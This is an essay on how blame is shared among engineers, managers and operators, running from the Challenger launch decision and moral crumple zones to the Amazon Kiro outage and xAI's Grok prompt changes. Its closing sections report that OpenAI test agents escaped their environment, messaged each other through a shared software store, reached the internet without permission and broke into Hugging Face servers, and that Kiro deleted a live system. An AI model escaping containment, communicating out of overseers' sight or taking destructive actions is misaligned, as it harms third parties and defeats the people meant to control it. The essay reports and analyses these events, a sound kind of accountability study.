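Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttles. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. In January 1985, after a cold launch, Boisjoly found that hot gas had got past the first of the two seals in some joints. Laboratory tests that March suggested that the cold was the cause, since an O-ring lost contact with the surface it was sealing for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for ten minutes at 50°F. In July he warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company had 2,500 people working on the shuttle and assigned five engineers to the problem full-time.

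On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, the overnight forecast was 18°F. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the seals below 53°F. Two Thiokol vice-presidents, Lund and Joe Kilminster, supported them. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the contractor's advice but wouldn't launch against it. Kilminster asked for five minutes in private.

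In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that the general manager, Jerry Mason, then said they had to make "a management decision". Boisjoly and a colleague showed a sketch and photographs of the damage to the managers, who wouldn't discuss them. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Kilminster, voted without the engineers and recommended the launch. The next day Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

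| De George's condition | Boisjoly's position on the night |
|---|---|
| Serious harm | Met |
| Superiors told | Met, many times over the previous year |
| Every internal channel tried | Not met; the teleconference ended at 11 p.m. and the launch was the next morning |
| Convincing documents | Doubtful; hot gas had also escaped in a launch at 75°F, and he couldn't say how much the cold added to the risk |
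| Strong evidence that publicity would work | Doubtful; nobody knows whether a midnight call to a newspaper would have delayed the launch |

Under this rule, Boisjoly had no duty to go public, which seems right because he had already raised his objection with the people who could stop the launch. But the fourth condition gives a company some control over whether its engineers have that duty. Boisjoly's team had requested more O-ring tests in September 1985, and Thiokol scheduled them for mid-January. Prompt tests might have given him the evidence that would have obliged him to go public.

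Boisjoly also needed more evidence than usual to stop the launch. NASA normally expected contractors to prove that a launch was safe, but that night it expected Thiokol to prove that this one was unsafe. By the usual standard, his doubts should have been enough.

The rule concerns harm that somebody could still prevent, so it does not cover what Boisjoly did next. He gave his memos to the presidential commission investigating the disaster and contradicted his managers in testimony. Thiokol cut him off from the redesign of the seals, and a company president criticized him for "airing the company's dirty laundry". Honesty towards an inquiry explains the duty to give such evidence better than prevention does. In *Accountability*, Boisjoly complained that everyone involved in the launch decision had moved to another job or retired without penalty.

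### Was the launch a decision or a habit?

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she began studying the launch as a case of misconduct but changed her mind. She examined three apparent rule violations and found that each action had followed NASA's rules. For example, the commission was angry that a NASA manager had "waived" a launch constraint, a formal warning about a safety problem. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review and allowed an exception.

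Vaughan found a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Engineers noticed damage to the O-rings after a flight, analysed it and classed it as an acceptable risk. The next flight succeeded, so that level of damage became the standard for later decisions. Over several years they accepted more and more damage. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier risk assessments themselves, so managers had not simply overruled engineers. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission heard from only the seven who had opposed the launch.

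She concludes that conformity caused the disaster. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, saying, "You make us sound like puppets."

Boisjoly had a point about his own memo. Vaughan treats the word "catastrophe" in it as routine language, since NASA gave more than 700 shuttle parts the same rating as the boosters. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "real fear" of losing a flight, and that phrase did not come from NASA's rating system.

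Russell Boisjoly and colleagues argue the opposite, that blaming the system hides particular people's decisions. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, both imposed the launch constraint and waived it. NASA's procedures required somebody to report such constraints to the next level of management, but the commission found that nobody had done so. Vaughan could be right that the waiver was legitimate, even if the failure to report it wasn't.

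Her account is convincing about the years before the launch, but less so about the last evening. Lund and Kilminster could have refused to recommend the launch, because they had done so less than three hours earlier. They received no new data before changing their answer. Mason later told the commission he had understood that NASA wouldn't launch unless Thiokol agreed. Habit may explain why the managers found it easy to change their answer. If so, that would be a reason to judge them less harshly, but by Thompson's tests they were still responsible.

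TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision* cautions that a disaster doesn't prove the decision before it was wrong, because no space flight is completely safe. But even if the shuttle had landed safely, the managers would have been wrong to reverse technical advice without new evidence.

### "Someone else would have done it"

People who take part in a harmful project often say that refusing would have changed nothing. This excuse assumes that a replacement would have done the same work, and that people are responsible only for what would not have happened without them.

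The first premise is often only partly true. Suppose a company plans to release a product with a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would kill 50 people, or one expected death. An engineer could refuse to finish her part, but the company would have a 90 per cent chance of finding an equally good replacement. Now suppose instead that she is one of five reviewers, any of whom can stop the release, and that the other four approve it.

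| | Replaceable engineer | One of five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of release if she goes along | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of release if she refuses | 90% | 0% |
| Expected deaths her refusal prevents | 0.1 | 1 |

The engineer makes only a tenth as much difference as the reviewer, but still makes some. Although five people signed, the reviewer can't claim that she bears only a fifth of the responsibility, because her refusal alone would have been enough.

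Having five reviewers may make each of them less careful. If each has an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 per cent (0.4 to the fifth power). If each relies on the others and their individual chance of noticing it drops to 20 per cent, the chance that all five miss it is about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power).

Thompson rejects the second premise because if the excuse works for one replaceable person, it works for every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been needed had nobody else been ready to do the same. This is the right approach to blame, but someone deciding what to do still needs to consider the replacement. If the engineer's successor were careless enough to raise the risk from 2 to 3 per cent, her refusal would increase the expected deaths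 from 1 to 1.35 (0.9 × 0.03 × 50).

### "My part was small"

The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives the best-known answer to this excuse in *Complicity* (2000). He discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made much difference to the destruction. Kutz argues that each crew member was still accountable because he intentionally took part in what the crews did together.

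The argument works best when the group intends the harm. Nobody at Thiokol intended to kill astronauts, so it applies there only if we describe the joint act as launching despite a known danger. Kilminster took part in that act by signing the recommendation. A machinist who had made a booster casing months earlier was not complicit, because the machinist knew nothing about the cold. Someone who knew of the danger but played a minor part may owe the families an explanation without deserving punishment.

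### "I was following the process"

When the commission asked Mulloy why he hadn't told his superiors about the engineers' objections, he said that the matter belonged at his level and that no launch rule had been broken. He was right that NASA had no rule about the temperature of the joints, but he could have passed on the objections anyway.

Ben Powers, a NASA engineer who also opposed the launch, told his boss but took his objection no further. "You don't override your chain of command," he said. His excuse is better than Mulloy's because he had reported the problem to someone with more authority, while Mulloy had authority and kept the problem to himself.

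Following procedure is usually a good defence for a frontline worker. The operators at Chernobyl would have had a fairer hearing in 1986 if investigators had checked what the procedures required. The defence is weaker for people who write the procedures or can make exceptions to them.

### "I stayed to improve it from inside"

Thompson takes this claim more seriously because it gives a reason why staying was right. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a student summary of the 1980 paper, his example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out someone who would do worse.

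The claim holds only if staying changes some decisions, and if the good this does outweighs the help that the person's ordinary work gives the project. Someone who is well paid to stay can easily believe both. Anyone who makes the claim should be able to name a decision that went differently because of them, and to say in advance what would make them leave. Boisjoly could have named the team that Thiokol set up after his memo, though it was a small achievement, with only five engineers.

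### What people owe next

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame was often the wrong place to start. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she discusses sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners all contribute to the bad conditions there, mostly while following accepted rules. She argues that they share a responsibility to change those conditions, whether or not they are to blame. How much each owes depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act with others.

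On this view, the managers of a dangerous project owe more than its engineers because they can change more. But Young's last factor, collective ability, means that engineers also have to consider what they could do together, since ten specialists who refuse together are much harder to replace than one.

Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to the book that a duty to act must eventually lead to blame for those who don't. A manager who accepts responsibility for improving safety and does nothing for five years has done something wrong. Her objection seems correct, and Thompson's overseers would face blame in the same way.

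### Computing and the power to object

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. She describes three further barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody seems at fault. They blame the computer. And software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for the damage those products cause. She recommends clear standards of care for programmers and strict liability for some kinds of software, which would make producers pay for harm even without proof that anyone was careless.

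In the Post Office scandal, people trusted the computer system and blamed the branch operators. Nissenbaum's remedies would still have helped the operators, because Fujitsu and the Post Office would have had more reason to look for faults in the system.

A standard of care is little use if programmers can't act on it. In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. These ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist, and included military work and surveillance. Many engineers recognized a problem but felt unable to resolve it, because of their employer's incentives or because they couldn't risk losing a salary or a visa. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need more collective power, and that teaching them to spot ethical problems is not enough.

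These were people's own accounts of what they could do, and someone who kept quiet has a reason to remember having no choice. In another 2023 study, Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many didn't see the questions in ethical guidelines as theirs to answer, because their work was one component among many that other people would combine. This is again the excuse of having played only a small part, although someone who makes a general-purpose component may really not know how others will use it.

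### Are AI researchers like refinery operators?

Many people would say that AI researchers owe far more than the operators at Texas City did. A frontline worker has little say over design, but researchers design the system. The best of them can live on savings for a while and quickly find another job. They also understand the technology better than most of their managers, and an employer who has trouble replacing them has to listen. An operator who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days had none of these advantages. The difference is very large by Young's standards of power and privilege.

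*Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a paper on the dispute over De George, argues that engineers have the same duties as any other employee in a relevantly similar position. If so, a researcher's duties depend on what that person knows and can change, not on the job title. Someone who decides whether a model is ready for release is in much the same position as the four managers at Thiokol. A contractor who tests the model for a few weeks and never learns what the company did with the results is closer to a frontline worker.

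Boisjoly's case also shows that an expert can lack the authority to decide. He had 25 years' experience and was regarded as the leading American expert on these seals, yet he had no vote. Being able to leave makes objecting less risky, which is a good reason to expect more objections from well-paid researchers than from operators. But it doesn't give researchers the power to stop anything, and a company may carry on as before once they have gone. Some researchers also can't leave as easily as it seems, because a visa or unvested shares tie them to one employer.

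Researchers can do most of what they owe without resigning or going to the press. They can put their objections in writing, ask who will decide and refuse to sign a safety claim they think is false. Senior researchers risk very little by taking these steps, so they have little excuse not to. A junior researcher on a visa risks more by objecting and could fairly leave more of it to senior colleagues, but she still shouldn't sign a claim she thinks is false.

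## Who is blamed when a worker is supervising an automated system?

Someone supervising an automated machine may have only a second or two to notice that it has gone wrong and take over, whereas an engineer asked to sign a safety claim usually has time to read it. If the supervisor fails, investigators will find an obvious human error, even if the machine was doing nearly all the work and other people had designed it.

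The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator with limited control can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology. Unlike a scapegoat, whom a company can choose after an accident, a moral crumple zone exists beforehand because control has passed to the machine while the person remains formally responsible.

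### Pilots and reactor operators

Aviation shows most clearly how blame falls on the worker supervising an automated system. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even though autopilots now do much of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot then can't cope, officially only the pilot has failed.

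In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. French investigators criticized the training and the warnings as well as the crew, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

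Elish's other main case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

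The press did not blame the technicians who operated the Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Another reason she suggests is that the machine had failed to work as designed, and the technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong. She expects moral crumple zones after accidents that get immediate publicity and in which the operator knew there was a problem but lacked the information or power to fix it.

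Elish's cases fit the idea imperfectly. She acknowledges that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so their control was limited but considerable. She also studies news coverage rather than legal liability. A criminal case over the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car tested the idea.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands and foot near the controls, take over in an emergency and report anything unusual on a tablet.

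The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looked down |
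| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel | Steered left |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, which made it harder to detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The software gave Vasquez no warning when the delay began. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would slow it by about 20 mph every second. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber had designed the car to deactivate it whenever the self-driving software was running.

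But the NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The police figure supports this. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in roughly 70 feet, which it was covering in just over a second. To stop in time, a driver who needed a second and a half to react would have had to notice Herzberg a little over two and a half seconds before impact. Vasquez, whose phone records show that she was streaming a television show, looked up about one second before impact.

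### Culture for the company, a conviction for the driver

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The culture finding was about the company and rested on particular decisions. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one, and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

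This is a good example of culture framing directed at the blunt end. Even so, the NTSB ranked the driver's conduct above the company's.

The criminal case followed the usual pattern of charging the person nearest the hazard. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. In March 2019 a prosecutor from Yavapai County, who had taken the case because the local office had a possible conflict of interest, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The NTSB didn't adopt its report until November, so the prosecutor decided without its finding on safety culture.

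In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. A court could reduce her felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. The article also reports that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

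When Elish wrote about the crash, it was still possible that Vasquez had been looking at the car's own screen. She was in fact streaming a show, a serious choice for someone responsible for a moving car, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone. But the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber relied on her attention as its main protection in an emergency without checking that she was attentive.

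Uber could have applied Reason's substitution test by checking its own recordings to see whether comparable drivers behaved the same way. If many drivers looked at their phones, Vasquez would still be at fault, but the case against the managers who left each driver alone and unwatched would be much stronger.

### How people share out blame

An experiment suggests why the driver in such a case gets more blame than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary cases in which two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But if a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

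This fits two of the real cases. The technicians using the Therac-25 had done nothing obviously wrong, and the press blamed the machine. In Tempe both the software and the driver failed, and the researchers would expect people to blame the machine less in such a case. They worry that the public will therefore react too weakly to faulty automation, and that juries are a poor way to set standards for it. But their participants judged short imaginary cases, and a jury that spent days hearing about Uber's decisions might divide the blame differently.

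### Amazon's "user error"

Employers can now give software agents control of live computer systems and have an engineer supervise them. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending stopped working in part of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that the tool was down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

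The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports the newspaper's finding that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers in this incident and a second one didn't need a colleague's approval, which AWS would normally have required. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting, and that anyone with those permissions could have caused the same damage with another tool or by hand. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It also said that the incident affected only one service in one region and that no customer had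 contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

Much of this reply is convincing. A role that lets one person delete a live system is dangerous whatever tool that person uses, and restricting it protects against typing mistakes as well as errors by agents. Amazon's explanation also led to sensible changes, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems and staff training.

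The phrase "user error" is harder to defend. If the engineer had more permissions than anyone expected, whoever set them up may well have made the mistake. Amazon's remedy was peer review, which changes how the company organizes its work and so goes beyond correcting a user's error. The comparison with other tools is also incomplete, because an engineer working by hand could have deleted the environment only by choosing to. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product.

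Amazon had also been pressing its engineers to use such tools. In November 2025 it made Kiro its recommended tool, in a memo that it confirmed to Reuters (The Star, *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, 2025). It wanted 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that managers closely tracked adoption. A weekly target doesn't require anyone to skip a check, so it can't explain the outage by itself, but it does make it less fair to treat using an agent as purely the engineer's decision. A year later Amazon revised its guidelines for engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use, according to Bishop's *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (2026).

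In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages in a week. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes an internal document that cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

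Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, thinks Amazon is sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its product. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) says the company has cut thousands of jobs, pushed the remaining staff to use AI and then blamed them for supervising it badly. He also says Amazon usually handles ordinary outages very well and doesn't publish rebuttals about them. The comparison with Vasquez is limited because Amazon named no engineer, the published accounts mention no punishment, and nobody was hurt.

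### What a supervisor must be able to see and do

It is fair to blame a worker for failing to supervise a machine only if they could have supervised it properly. To do that, they need to see what it is doing, have time to respond and be able to stop it.

| | Could they see the problem? | Did they have time? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Poorly; the indirect reading misled them | Yes | Yes, with better information |
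| Air France pilots | Partly; the stall warning misled them | About four minutes | Yes |
| Vasquez | Yes, if she watched the road | Several seconds, if she watched the road | Yes |
| AWS engineer | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if Kiro was set to ask first |

On these tests Vasquez is the easiest of the four to blame, but the table leaves out whether a person can keep up the job for hours. Elish cites research showing that pilots become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, and that their skills fade. Google's self-driving car project couldn't solve this problem, so it stopped relying on a human to take over in difficult moments. A company that still relies on a human should expect lapses and plan for them, for example with a second driver or an alarm that sounds when the driver looks away. After the crash, Uber brought back the second driver and began monitoring drivers' attention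 in real time.

Requiring an engineer to approve an agent's actions has a similar weakness. If the agent makes 100 requests a day, and one in 5,000 would delete something vital, the engineer will approve harmless requests for about 50 working days, on average, before a dangerous one appears. By then, the engineer may hardly be reading them. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

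It is fairer to blame a supervisor who also chose the limits on the system. Nolan describes Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who let Anthropic's Claude Code update his website and lost a database of years of course data, which he later recovered. Grigorev said he had relied too much on the agent and removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He could have kept those checks, and no employer had set him a target.

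One of Amazon's own teams has since described a more careful arrangement, in which an agent diagnoses faults in the service behind Kiro (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). Almost 97 per cent of the agent's actions only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest, so an engineer has few dangerous requests to check. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and within 14 minutes the agent had produced a diagnosis, ruled out the alternatives and recommended next steps. The engineer on call read the report and decided what to do.

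Having an engineer supervise the agent is much safer than letting it delete things unsupervised. But the engineer is still formally responsible for a decision based almost entirely on the agent's account of the evidence. If the diagnosis is wrong, blaming the engineer is fair only if they could have looked at the underlying data themselves and their managers would have accepted the delay.

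## How have AI developers allotted blame among their own staff?

Amazon blamed "user error" for its outage but said nothing about the user's character. A co-founder of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in February 2025, saying that a new employee had made a mistake because they hadn't absorbed the company's culture. OpenAI attributed a much more serious failure in 2026 mainly to the behaviour of its AI models.

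### A newcomer at xAI

xAI's chatbot, Grok, follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. Soon after xAI released Grok 3, users discovered that the prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk had promoted the chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking".

VentureBeat reported that Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, replied on X that the person responsible was "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He wished the employee had asked for confirmation first. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes his other posts. He said that the employee had thought the change would help, that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He also said "the system is working as it should" because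 xAI lets anyone read its prompts.

Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" Another user replied that of course they couldn't, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused xAI's management of "throwing an employee under the bus". Soto was not neutral, since he worked for a competitor and had turned down an approach from xAI.

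De Kraker's question matters most. If xAI required a second person to approve changes, Babuschkin should have explained how this one got through. If it didn't, the employee broke no rule. Babuschkin said he wished the employee had asked, which suggests that asking was a custom, and new employees are the least likely to know a company's customs. A mandatory approval step would have caught the change no matter who made it.

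In Babuschkin's favour, he didn't name the employee, and the open prompt let outsiders catch the change quickly. A careful engineer might also have asked before telling a chatbot to hide criticism of the company's owner. But a week earlier, when Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, Babuschkin had called that a "really terrible and bad failure" and said that xAI had patched it. Nolan's account of that episode doesn't mention an employee or the company's culture.

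### The second change to Grok

In May 2025, Grok began inserting false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" by an employee who had bypassed its code review. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI did not disclose who the employee was or how they had made the change. xAI later blamed the same change for an answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews.

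If xAI's account is right, this employee was more at fault than the one in February, because someone who evades a review knows they are breaking a procedure. That could count as reckless under Reason's questions. But outsiders can't check the account, or tell whether the employee was a junior acting alone or someone senior whom colleagues were reluctant to challenge. Keeping the name secret protected the employee from abuse, but it also let xAI avoid answering that question.

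xAI then added checks to its code review, took measures to stop employees changing the prompt without authorization, promised constant monitoring of Grok and said it would publish the prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. None of these controls depends on what a new employee has absorbed. They largely address the question De Kraker had asked three months earlier. Reason would also ask whether the two changes came from different people. If they did, the cause lay at least partly in how xAI controlled its prompts.

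### How OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August. It describes several occasions on which people at the company saw signs of trouble:

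| Date | What happened | Who appears in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used a shared software store as a message board and reached the internet without permission | "An internal team" saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board | "On-call response staff" advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store, and rebuilt it | Leaders of incident response didn't know about the message board |
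| 7 July | The tests resumed | Nobody in particular |

A team and some on-call staff knew about the message board, while leaders are described as not having realized. This account leaves out who made the most important decision, which was to resume the tests.

The report doesn't accuse the on-call staff of anything, though. It doesn't name them or call their advice a mistake, and says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's accompanying blog post said those signals should have triggered one.

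The on-call staff do fairly well on Reason's questions. OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing a test, which suggests that nobody had said clearly who could stop one. An internal team had also seen disallowed internet access a month earlier and had not stopped it. When two groups respond to a danger in much the same way, it is probably because of what the organization had taught them to treat as normal. Vaughan similarly described how NASA's engineers gradually came to accept O-ring damage.

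The leaders' ignorance is a weaker defence. They were responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, so they also had to make sure that news of this kind reached them. Thompson would accept the excuse only if they couldn't reasonably have done so.

OpenAI's remedies mostly change how the organization works. A monitoring system now pages staff at any hour about the most serious alerts, and they can end the experiment. If the teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff now need a good reason to continue, whereas in June they saw no sufficient reason to stop. Morton Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite change on the night before the Challenger launch, when NASA expected them to prove that flying was unsafe.

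Outsiders have examined the agents much more closely than the staff. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step reasoning. But the team's observation in May and the advice of 27 June fell outside that period, and no similar record of the staff's thinking is public. By contrast, the board that investigated the Columbia accident could follow NASA managers' decisions as closely as the damage to the wing.

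### Three dismissals in October

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, but they said the reasons didn't make sense.

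Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) report what each side said:

| | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job"; he got no details and nothing in writing |
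| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any, and the reason was a pretext |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked |

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They say that they followed the working norms of the time and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get people fired, they write, everyone at the company "is left guessing where the line is". They deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They also urge the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, work with outside evaluators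 and protect open debate.

OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News (2026), *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told NPR that all three employees had broken policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

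The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Two of the three had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company, which makes their suspicion understandable. But that work also gave them a lot of sensitive material, and so more chances to mishandle it. Wang's account explains how she could open the executive's inbox, but not whether she opened it after she no longer needed it for work. Both explanations could be partly true if OpenAI enforced real rules against these three but overlooked violations by others.

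OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing its rules on talking to evaluators, which wouldn't require discussing anybody's conduct. It says its policies are clear, but the former employees say that staff no longer know what is allowed. Reason asks whether a procedure was available, workable and intelligible before he blames anyone for breaking it, and outsiders could judge the published rules by the same criteria. An independent reviewer could examine the confidential evidence and check whether colleagues who had done the same things kept their jobs.

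Korbak and Balesni repeated on 23 October that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). They had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

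Neither side says the three caused the break-in, so this case differs from BP's dismissal of its operators. It is closer to the problem just culture is meant to solve. If staff come to believe that people who help an inquiry lose their jobs, fewer will help the next one, even if the belief is mistaken. OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't punish people for raising concerns may not change their minds while the reasons for the dismissals stay secret.

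### Does "rogue agent" language protect managers?

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could also blame its models. Its report describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", meaning the models pursued aims their developers hadn't intended. It attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that "models resorting to misaligned strategies" had driven it. According to CyberScoop, the August report treated the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

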